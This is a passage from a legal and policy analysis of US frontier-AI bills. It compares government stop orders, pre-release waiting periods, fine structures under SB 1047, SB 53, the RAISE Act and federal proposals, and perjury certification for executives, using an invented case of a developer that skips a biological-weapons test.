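New models can also fall outside the bill. It covers companies that offer a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, but an unreleased model has no customers or sales. The Secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation, but could not change the definition of covered incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face is part of the bill's background, but it began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released,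 as Broadband Breakfast points out.

The Lieu bill gives companies faster access to a court. A company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of a stop order, and the bill does not require it to wait for a second, final order. The company also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary must answer within five days, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force while the Secretary decides.

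Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act might undercut Lieu's bill if Congress passed both. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident, but officials rarely shut something down only for that reason. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to Lieu's bill that expressly refers to section 8.

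In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also give developers a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

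The reports leave open whether the government or the company would have to go to court first. If an official could block a release without a court's approval, the model would stay off the market while a judge considered the company's challenge. If the government needed a court's approval first, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, the company could launch in the meantime. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted on September 14 that no text had been published.

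Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. In the invented case, a developer that had skipped its own biological-weapons test would have to explain why that was reasonable. Under section 8, the Secretary must instead prove that the model is an imminent risk.

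Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election.

### Approval, or only a wait

When a law relies on stop orders, a launch goes ahead if officials do nothing. Rules that apply before every release can change that default, and existing law has two models for such rules. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the sale is blocked if the agency does not act. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they can complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

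The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, falls between a stop order and a requirement for approval before release. It would set up an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part and supply the materials the department requests, such as code or model weights. A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly, because the bill does not require the model to pass the evaluation.

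The department could still delay a launch by requesting more material, since a developer that had not yet supplied it would be out of compliance. That gives officials some of the power of a licensing agency without a standard for using it. A drafter who wants an evaluation before every launch should specify when the evaluation is complete and what happens if the results are poor.

Another Senate bill, which opponents blocked in September 2026, called for 45 days of government access to a model before release. The developer would have to wait out that period but would not need the government's approval to release the model. If testers found a serious danger on day 40, they would need some other power to keep the model off the market after day 45.

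In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would matter most in the in-house variant of the case, because it applies to a company's use of its own model and would not by itself delay a public launch.

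| Proposal | If officials do nothing | Consent or wait? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | The launch goes ahead | Neither |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The launch goes ahead | Neither |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | The launch apparently goes ahead | Neither, as reported |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The launch goes ahead if the developer has joined the program and supplied what the department requested | Participation, without a required pass |
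| 45-day access bill | The launch goes ahead after 45 days | Wait |
| Amodei's proposals | The launch goes ahead; use of a much stronger model to build the next one starts after 60 to 90 days | Wait, plus a power to block training |

None of these proposals clearly requires the government to approve each model. The choice between requiring approval and requiring only a waiting period matters most when the agency is short of staff. A backlog would keep safe models off the market, perhaps for months, if developers needed approval, but it would let dangerous models be released unexamined if developers only had to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology identified the risk of unexamined releases as a weakness of mandatory CAISI testing.

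A waiting period and a stop order work better together. Testers with 45 days of access could find the evidence the Secretary needs for an emergency order, and the order could keep the model off the market after the wait ended. The combination would still need a rule about which test results are bad enough to stop a launch. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment (ARI, 2026). Such standards could include that rule.

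### Speed, error and political abuse

An official can act faster than a court because officials do not have to wait for a hearing. When a developer is publishing model weights, a delay of a few hours may make the order useless. But a California judge can grant a restraining order within a day or two, so the advantage over state courts is small when the state has a clear breach and a willing witness. The advantage is much larger when the developer has broken no promise, because a state court may then have nothing to enforce.

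Acting quickly also means acting on weak evidence. The June export controls affected far more people than the department had restricted, apparently because nobody had worked out how Anthropic could separate foreign users from American ones. Section 8 would reduce this risk by allowing narrow orders and requiring each order to describe its restrictions, but a Secretary acting quickly could still make a similar mistake. A mistaken order does less harm before a launch than after one, because no hospital or business depends on the model yet.

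Comparing the cost of a provisional order with the harm it might prevent suggests how much error to tolerate. The order could cost the developer in the example at most about $257 million. If the feared epidemic would cost $100 billion, an order at that maximum cost is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of the epidemic by at least about 0.26 percentage points. A universal 45-day wait would have the same cost per launch if it began when the model was otherwise ready, but it would apply to every covered model, and most of them are presumably much less worrying than one with a missing test. Starting the wait while the developer was still preparing the launch would cost much less, but the testers might then examine a version that later changed.

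Officials may not follow this calculation. They could issue too many orders, because they face public blame for wrongly allowing a catastrophe, while a wrongly delayed launch hurts a company and its customers. They could also issue too few, because of industry lobbying or a belief that delay would help China.

The most serious objection is the risk of political abuse. In *The President and the Power Grid*, legal scholars Klass and Owen (2026) describe how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep aging coal plants from retiring. In May 2025, the department ordered a Michigan plant to stay open for 90 days, and later renewed the order. A section 8 final order would also last 90 days and be renewable, so a Secretary could try to turn an emergency measure into a lasting policy, or use it against a company that had criticized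 the administration.

Section 8 has better protections than a bare emergency power. The Secretary must put the facts in writing, state the conditions for lifting the order, send Congress a copy within three days and make a new finding for each renewal. A court can review final orders. The exclusivity rule also makes it harder for a president to stop a model on the same grounds by other means with fewer limits.

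These protections are weakest during the first 45 days. The Secretary must publish a written reason for withdrawing an order but need not publish a provisional order that lapses, so the public might never learn of it. A Secretary could threaten a company with a ruinous delay just before a major launch, obtain an unrelated concession, and then withdraw the order or let it lapse before any court could examine the evidence. Allowing a judge to review a provisional order within, say, a week would prevent much of this. The order could stay in force during the review, so the government could still act quickly. The judge would have to assess technical evidence in a few days, but the review could be limited to whether the Secretary had any reasonable basis for acting.

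A Secretary can also abuse the power by not using it. Section 8 does not let a state, a verification organization or a member of the public compel an order, so a friendly company might escape one that a rival would receive. According to Rozen, Trump said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools. An administration that takes this view might leave a new power unused. A waiting period is less open to favoritism because it applies to every covered developer without case-by-case decisions.

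### Does a missing test show imminent risk?

In the hypothetical case, the Secretary knows that the developer skipped a biological-weapons test but not what the test would have found. This is a particular problem for biological weapons because the definition of catastrophic risk counts a model's help with them only if that help is "not publicly available." The skipped test might have been the best way to learn whether the model helps a novice more than a search engine would.

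The stronger reading of the bill is that the Secretary needs some fact pointing toward danger beyond a missing test, which only leaves the risk unknown. The Secretary could argue, as an attorney general might under a deployment prohibition, that releasing a powerful model untested is itself a risk, because the bill requires only a foreseeable risk, which is less than a demonstrated ability. But if a missing test were enough, the Secretary could suspend any new model on the day its training ended, before anyone had tested it, and the requirement of a factual basis for the finding would mean very little.

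That fact could be something other than a test result for this exact model. For example, the developer's previous model could have come close to the danger threshold, competitors' models of similar size could have given substantial help with pathogens, or the employee could have heard a manager cancel the test because early results looked bad. Any of these, combined with the missing test, would support a reasonable preliminary determination. The last would be the strongest because it concerns the model itself and suggests that the developer expected to fail.

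The verification organization faces the same problem. It judges whether safeguards are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it might well conclude that a developer cannot ensure this without testing. But the 72-hour referral also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so an organization that is merely unsure has no duty to refer the case.

The organization might instead have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable assessment no longer holds. The developer then has seven days to describe its response. If the organization reached its conclusion on the day of the employee's call and took the full seven days to report, the developer's response would be due on launch day.

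If the Secretary has grounds for a provisional order, the 45 days it lasts are long enough to settle the factual question. The developer could run the test to get the order lifted. If the developer refused, the Under Secretary could order the verification organization to make its own assessment. By the hearing decision on April 10, the Secretary would probably have a result to rely on, or would have to explain why there was none.

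Without further facts, section 8 would probably not stop the launch on March 8. A drafter could close this gap by adding a second, weaker kind of order that required only findings that comparable models have shown a dangerous ability and that the developer has not completed a recognized test for it. The order would last until the developer finished the test, up to a limit of perhaps 21 days, and a bad result would support an ordinary emergency order. The developer could object that it was losing time without proof of danger, but it could end the delay by running a test it had promised in its own framework.

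## Fines: training compute cost, fixed caps and daily penalties

In the hypothetical case, the attorney general can still sue for a fine if neither a court nor the Secretary of Commerce stops the launch. Whether a fine deters an early launch depends as much on how a court counts violations as on the amount the statute sets.

### SB 1047's percentage

SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one. Under AGORA's copy of the final text, a court would calculate this cost using average cloud prices at the time of training. For a hypothetical model whose computing power cost $500 million by that measure, the caps would be $50 million and $150 million.

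A June 2024 amendment to the bill replaced the developer's own account of what it had spent with the market price. thezvi welcomed this in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* as a guard against "Hollywood Accounting", in which film studios arrange costs so that a successful film shows no profit on paper. Without the change, a developer could rent chips from a sister company at a tenth of the going rate and report $50 million for a training run worth $500 million, which would set its first cap at $5 million. The market price also treats a company that owns its chips the same as one that rents them.

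But compute has no single market price. thezvi cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in early 2024, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the choice of chip could have decided whether a model of that size was covered. The coverage clause relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost, but the penalty clause did not, so a court could have reached a different figure when setting a fine.

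Developers rarely publish their training costs. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index used cloud prices to estimate that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Ten percent of those sums is $7.8 million and $19.1 million. By outside estimates, however, both models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered them. The $500 million figure in the invented case is for a considerably larger run.

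Even with a high cap, a state also can't collect a fine from a company that has no money. SB 1047 let a court make affiliated companies pay if they had "purposely and unreasonably" set up their corporate structure to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act have no such provision, so a state would have to rely on general corporate law, under which courts seldom hold one company liable for another's debts.

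### How cheaper training shrinks the fine

Training compute cost leaves out salaries, data and the computers that serve customers. The bill also did not specify whether failed experiments counted. These gaps matter more because the remaining cost does not reflect how dangerous or profitable the model was.

If cloud prices halved and better methods halved the computing power needed, a developer could match the example model's abilities for $125 million, and the first cap would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million. After one more halving, the model would cost $62.5 million and SB 1047 would not cover it, because the bill's threshold starts at $100 million and rises with inflation. An earlier draft had also covered models about as capable as those that 10^26 operations could produce in 2024. thezvi objected that dropping this test would make the law weaken over time instead of strengthening.

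Distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) makes the problem worse because it can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 1047 would have covered a small model trained from scratch this way only if its own training passed the thresholds, because such a model is not a copy of the original.

New York handled this better. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. A 10% formula would have capped the fine for a model just over that line at about $500,000, whereas the act set a fixed cap of $10 million regardless of training cost. A drafter who prefers a percentage could include the larger model's training cost in the base.

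Under SB 1047, a company that spent more than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune someone else's covered model could become a developer. The bill left unclear whether the cap on that company's fine would depend on the cost of the fine-tuning alone or also on the cost of the original training. Counting only the fine-tuning could mean a cap of little more than $1 million.

### The harm condition

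The August 2024 amendments limited the compute-based fine to violations that caused harm or were themselves "an imminent risk or threat to public safety." In the hypothetical case, this made the $50 million fine for the skipped test largely unavailable before launch.

The state could have argued that "imminent" described only "risk", so that any "threat to public safety" would qualify, however distant. A developer could have replied, probably with the better argument, that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, since nearly every imminent risk is also a threat.

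It was also unclear when the 30% cap would apply. If a developer skipped tests for two models without hurting anyone, and then a third untested model caused injuries, that would ordinarily be called its third violation, but it would be the first to meet the harm condition. With the invented figures, the cap would differ by $100 million depending on which count applied.

A large fine with a harm condition can still average more than a small fine without one. If courts always imposed the maximum, SB 1047's $50 million cap would produce a higher expected fine than SB 53's $1 million cap as long as the state could meet the condition in more than one case in 50. But most of those cases would involve harm that had already happened. For a breach discovered two weeks before launch, the state could more easily obtain the $1 million fine.

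### How New York arrived at $10 million and $30 million

New York's bill, which MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) described as inspired by SB 1047, also began with percentage caps. The version introduced in March, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set them at 5% and 15%. These were half of California's percentages, but they applied to the combined compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, so training one model more cheaply would have lowered the caps only slightly. If the hypothetical developer had spent $2 billion on training all its frontier models, its caps would have been $100 million and $300 million, twice those under SB 1047.

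A later print from the New York State Senate replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million. These are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the compute cost above which both states' bills covered a model, so the sponsors may have converted California's formula into dollars.

The drafting history does not establish that, because the amended print gives no reason for its figures. They replaced percentages of 5 and 15, which would have produced fines of $5 million and $15 million at the same threshold. The new figures keep the earlier one-to-three ratio but may otherwise just be round numbers. The percentage formula had relied on a duty to report total compute cost to the attorney general each year. The same print dropped that duty, so the sponsors may simply have wanted fines that required no calculation.

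The change to fixed caps favored the biggest companies. It raised the first-violation cap for developers that had spent less than $200 million on training frontier models and lowered it for those that had spent more. For the hypothetical developer, the cap fell from $100 million to $10 million. The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* described the bill with these fixed caps as already "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs.

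The 2026 rewrite then cut both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, which Morrison Foerster says brings them closer to California's. California's own figure was still undecided in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the bill, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) referred to "an unspecified civil penalty".

### The designs compared

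The three enacted laws now have similar caps on fines. The California Legislature set a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no increase for repeat offenders. The New York Legislature's current text sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins reports the same figures for Illinois. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

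The federal bills set penalties by the day. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would set fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill would set a minimum penalty of $1 million for each day a developer deploys a model without taking part in its program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

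| Text | First violation | Later violations | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | Up to 10% of training compute cost | Up to 30% | Harm condition |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Up to 5% of compute cost for all frontier models | Up to 15% | No harm condition |
| RAISE Act, first version | Up to $10 million | Up to $30 million | Amount depends on severity |
| RAISE Act, rewritten; SB 315 | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Amount depends on severity; separate $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
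| SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Amount depends on severity |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 | Up to $1 million a day | Same | No harm condition |
| FRONTIER Act, missing filing | $10,000 a day | Same | Fixed amount |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Same | Applies to everyone the order binds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day | Same | Up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order |
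| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | Same | A minimum, not a cap |

The FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses contain two drafting faults. The $1 million fine applies to any violation of section 4, which includes the filing duty, so a developer that forgets to file could arguably owe up to $1 million a day on top of the fixed $10,000. A court would probably apply only the more specific $10,000 clause, but a few added words could remove the doubt. Section 5's list of punishable violations also includes subsection (k), which lets states opt in and imposes no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. A developer that destroyed those records might therefore owe no fine under section 5.

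### What counts as one violation

None of the three state penalty clauses defines what counts as one violation. The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI released three models without risk tiers in four categories. The maximum fine under SB 53 would be $3 million if each model is one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier is one.

"Subsequent" is ambiguous too. If a developer in New York skips required tests for two models and the state sues over both together, the second may count as a subsequent violation, for a total fine of up to $4 million. The developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has ruled on the first, because higher fines are meant to punish companies that ignored a warning. On that reading, the maximum is $2 million. Under SB 1047, the two readings would differ by $100 million if each model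 cost $500 million to train.

The total under a daily fine depends on when the violation ends. Suppose the framework required the biological-weapons test by a date that passed 30 days before launch. The attorney general would argue that the developer remains in breach until it runs the test, so up to $30 million has accumulated by launch day. The developer would argue that it missed one deadline, on one day, and owes at most $1 million. The FRONTIER Act's reference to a violation that "continues" supports the attorney general's position, because a duty to comply with a framework does not obviously expire when a deadline passes. If the framework instead barred release before the test, the count would start on day 14. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasted the daily fines in the earlier federal draft with the state laws' caps. The difference is greatest when a developer leaves a breach uncorrected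 for months.

California's unfair competition law provides another way to multiply a fine. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If the invented developer's website still promised the test and a court found that this had misled 200,000 customers, the same rate would produce a $250 million penalty. This theory requires a misleading statement, so it would be harder to use against a company that broke a vague promise or openly withdrew a precise one.

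Drafters can avoid much of this litigation by defining what counts as one violation. A bill could count one violation per model for each required test the developer hasn't completed, and count it again each day until the developer completes the test or withdraws the model. This would fit the purpose of a pre-release duty and reward developers for fixing the problem quickly.

### Would any of these fines deter the developer?

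The hypothetical developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $54.8 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of revenue. The company could easily pay that, but total revenue greatly overstates what it gains by launching early. Two weeks of revenue is $767 million, and most of that would come in anyway from customers using older models. The gain from launching two weeks early is the extra profit from having the new model on sale during that time.

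The first section estimated that gain at $80 million, about a tenth of two weeks' revenue. The true figure could be much lower if customers bought the model two weeks later, or higher if an early launch won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a rival. If the chance of having to pay is one in four, the maximum fines compare with the gain as follows.

| Maximum fine | As revenue | Expected penalty | Share of the $80 million gain |
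|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 26 minutes | $250,000 | 0.3% |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 79 minutes | $750,000 | 0.9% |
| $10 million (first RAISE Act, first violation) | 4.4 hours | $2.5 million | 3% |
| $14 million (FRONTIER Act, 14 days) | 6.1 hours | $3.5 million | 4% |
| $30 million (first RAISE Act, later violation) | 13 hours | $7.5 million | 9% |
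| $50 million (SB 1047, first violation) | 0.9 days | $12.5 million | 16% |
| $150 million (SB 1047, later violation) | 2.7 days | $37.5 million | 47% |

No expected penalty in the table comes close to the $80 million gain. Even if the developer were certain to pay the maximum, only SB 1047's cap for later violations would exceed the gain, and the harm condition makes that fine hard to obtain before a release. The three states could each sue over the same broken promise, but the total for a first violation would rise only to $3 million. The one-in-four chance of a penalty may also be too high, since no penalty under SB 53 became public in the law's first eleven months.

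The conclusion does not depend much on the $80 million. A maximum fine of $1 million that the developer has a one in four chance of paying deters it only if it would gain less than $250,000 by breaking the rule, and this company earns that much revenue in less than seven minutes. The fine might be enough for a duty that costs almost nothing to obey, such as publishing a report the company has already written, but it is far too small for a duty that can delay a launch.

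A daily fine can be a stronger deterrent, but only if the violation lasts a long time. The developer could launch on day 14, run the test over the next two weeks and owe at most $14 million under the FRONTIER Act, counting from launch. With a one-in-four chance of being fined, the violation would have to last more than 320 days at $1 million a day before the expected fine outweighed the gain from launching early, and the public would be using an untested model during that time.

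The $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order is the only fine in the FRONTIER Act likely to outweigh the daily profit from breaking the rule. If the developer gains $80 million from two weeks on the market, it gains about $5.7 million a day, so the maximum fine outweighs that gain if the developer has more than a 57% chance of paying it. That chance should be high, because the Secretary knows about the order and can see whether the model is still available. However, the government must first issue the order, and the developer can wait to see whether it does.

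Biometric Update wrote that $1 million a day would "bite even the sector's largest companies". That is doubtful for this developer, which would gain more than $5 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal figure is a minimum, so the government could ask for more, but a developer deciding whether to launch cannot be sure a court would agree.

### Bad publicity

A lawsuit can cost a company much more than the fine. Business customers may delay contracts, skilled staff may leave, and legislators may use the case to pass a stricter law. If *R* is the money a developer would lose through such reactions when the state wins, it obeys when

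*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *g*.

If the developer faces the maximum $1 million fine in each of the three states, has a one in four chance of losing and stands to gain $80 million, *R* must exceed $317 million. That is about 1.6% of the developer's annual revenue, a loss that is plausible only if large customers leave. Bad publicity can also come without a court ruling, because an employee or a nonprofit can tell reporters, so the developer is more likely to suffer it than to pay a fine.

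Bad publicity is an unreliable deterrent. Customers may not understand what a missing biological-weapons test means, and they may care more about how well the model works. OpenAI faced a public complaint about its framework in February 2026, and the Midas Project alleged further breaches in releases later that year. If those allegations are correct, the publicity from the first complaint did not prevent the later breaches. Publicity works worst for a model that a company keeps in-house, because the public may never know it exists.

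A small fine can still be useful, mainly because it means a court has found that the developer broke the law. That judgment is harder to dismiss than an activist's complaint, and a company that signs contracts with banks or governments may have to disclose it.

### Should the fines be larger?

In *New York's RAISE Act*, Eden argued that the $1 million cap is "a rounding error" for companies with revenue in the tens of billions but could be an existential threat to a startup that trains a distilled model. The first point is right, as the table shows, but the second does not fit the law. New York's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup with $30 million in capital would not face it.

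Under a common economic rule, a fine should equal the expected harm from a breach divided by the chance of punishment. Suppose a skipped test would have cut the chance of a $100 billion epidemic by 0.1 percentage points. Skipping it then causes $100 million of expected harm, and with a one in four chance of punishment, the fine should be $400 million. If the test would have cut the chance by only 0.01 points, the fine should be $40 million. Nobody knows the true reduction to within a factor of ten, which is one reason legislators choose round numbers. Under this rule, the caps in the enacted state laws make sense only if the test does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

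Larger fines would also make suits more worthwhile for the state. An attorney general's office could easily spend more than $1 million in staff time suing a large developer over one test. SB 1047 would have let the state recover its attorney's fees and put the penalties into a fund for the attorney general's public-rights enforcement, but SB 53's penalty clause does neither.

The best argument against larger fines is that they would strengthen companies' existing incentive under SB 53 and its successors to write vague frameworks. If breaking a precise promise could cost $400 million, few companies would make one, and regulators would have little to enforce. Large fines carry less of this risk under a bill like the FRONTIER Act, because the government sets minimum requirements.

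Heavy fines can also discourage self-reporting. A developer that discovers it has missed a test may stay quiet if reporting the mistake would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A statute could cut the fine by, say, 90% for a developer that reports the breach before launch and delays the launch until it has finished the test. The Constitution may also limit very large fines.

The European Union's AI Act instead bases fines on revenue, allowing fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, the maximum fine is $600 million. With a one in four chance of being fined, the expected penalty is $150 million, nearly twice the gain from launching early. A fine of 1.6% of revenue would make the expected penalty equal to that gain.

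A revenue base does not shrink when training gets cheaper, and a developer cannot easily understate it, since investors and tax authorities check the same figure. But a cap based on revenue would be much larger for a company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud services than for a specialist AI company that commits the same breach, and it would be close to zero for a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few sales. A drafter could avoid that near-zero cap by setting the maximum at 2% of annual revenue or 30% of training compute cost, whichever is greater, and applying it only to breaches of testing duties. On the invented figures, that cap would be $400 million, while the cap for a late report or a missing address could stay at $1 million or less.

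## Perjury and other criminal liability

The company pays a fine, so the executives who approve an unlawful launch may lose nothing themselves. Early drafts of SB 1047 put a senior officer at personal risk by requiring a certification of the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. The FRONTIER Act would restore the threat of prison, but for defying an emergency order rather than for making a false statement.

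### The sworn certification

Under the July 3, 2024, text from the California Legislature, a developer had to send a certification to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The first certification was due within 30 days after the developer made the model available for commercial or public use, and the developer had to file another every year while the model remained in use. Besides certifying compliance, it had to cover three subjects:

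- the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the result of the developer's own assessment
- the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company followed it
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the documents the officer read, the testing behind the certification and the outside parties the company relied on

The first two subjects call for predictions about a model that nobody fully understands. The third is a record of what the officer did.

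The certification came after release, so a missing or false one could not be a reason to block the launch, and the requirement could only act as a deterrent. In the hypothetical case, an officer who approved the launch on day 14 would know that a sworn statement was due by day 44.

An earlier draft called for a sworn statement sooner. The April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer avoid many of the safety duties if it determined, before training, that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. The developer then had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. The draft excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had avoided. A developer that could not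 make this determination could still train the model if it took the required precautions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists the removal of this exemption among the committee's amendments.

### What perjury requires in California

California Penal Code section 118 makes it perjury to willfully state as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, something important that one knows to be false. The sentence is two, three or four years. Someone who honestly believes a false statement is not guilty, even if the belief is careless.

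Two less familiar rules would have mattered for AI certifications. Section 125 treats an unqualified statement by someone who does not know whether it is true as a knowing falsehood. An officer who had checked nothing would therefore have taken a risk by writing "we completed every test" instead of "staff told me that we completed every test." Under the other rule, one witness's word is not enough to prove that a statement was false, so prosecutors in the hypothetical case would need evidence beyond the employee's testimony, such as an email canceling the biological-weapons test.

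### The 2024 dispute

The startup accelerator Y Combinator argued in a letter that the perjury clause could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of what they had built. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) quoted that claim and called it "categorically false." He wrote that perjury means an intentional lie, and that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury."

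The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but that officers would have to make judgment calls about which risks to list and how to describe them. It said they would "potentially face criminal liability if they fail to include some dire consequence", however unlikely. The firm also wrote that it knew of no earlier law that made software developers swear to their products' risks before selling them.

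Wiener was right about the law. An officer who leaves out an unlikely disaster has misjudged the model but has not knowingly made a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz's own account of willfulness also included knowledge of the facts. The firm's point about timing fitted the April draft better than the July text, which put the first certification after release. Its earlier interview, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warned more accurately that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could mean jail, though that holds only if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

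The opponents had better arguments about how people would react to the threat. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. It cited research finding that, beyond a certain volume, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a fair objection to requiring predictions in the certification, but a weaker one to requiring a record of what the officer checked, since a long list of hypothetical dangers does not help an officer who has to name the documents they read.

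Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even less often, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a worry that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the threat of a perjury charge. That worry had some basis, because the attorney general controlled civil suits over the safety duties but county district attorneys can prosecute perjury. A district attorney could therefore have opened a criminal case that the attorney general thought unwise. Even a failed prosecution could leave an officer in legal trouble for years.

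### The unsworn statement that replaced it

The August amendments turned the certification into a "statement of compliance" and sent it to the attorney general, because they also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The final text, which AGORA reproduces, still required the same senior officer to sign and the statement to cover the same three subjects. The statement was still due within 30 days, but that period now also began when a developer first used a model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. An officer would therefore have had to sign a statement even about a model used only by the company's own staff, which the July text did not clearly require.

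Calvin summarized the change as "no new criminal liability" and said the statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Brookings describes that existing law as civil liability, but California Penal Code section 115, a criminal statute, might also have applied. It makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, with a sentence of up to three years. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeals court applied it to false fishing records that a state agency required, though the word "instrument" suggests deeds and similar papers. A prosecutor could have argued that the statute also covered a false statement of compliance. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

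The final bill's own sanctions for a false statement were weak, because the harm condition would have kept the attorney general from collecting the compute-based fine for a lie that caused no injury and posed no imminent threat. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules, which forbade knowing misrepresentations, would have faced a separate penalty without that condition. An outside auditor who lied about a harmless breach could therefore have been fined, while the developer would not have been fined if its chief technology officer had told the same lie.

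### What the threat of prison might have added

Brookings suggests that the change might not have made much difference, since perjury convictions are so rare. It probably would have led to few convictions, but a small chance of prison may still affect how an officer behaves, and the officer gains far less from an early launch than the company does. If the officer's share of the $80 million gain in the invented case is a $500,000 bonus, even a remote chance of a four-year sentence might outweigh it.

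A personal signature can also change how a company checks its own work. An officer who must swear that staff ran a test has a reason to ask for the results and to have the head of safety confirm them in writing. The final bill kept some of this pressure because it still named the signer and required a description of the checks, but it dropped the explicit warning above the signature and the clear felony liability that backed it.

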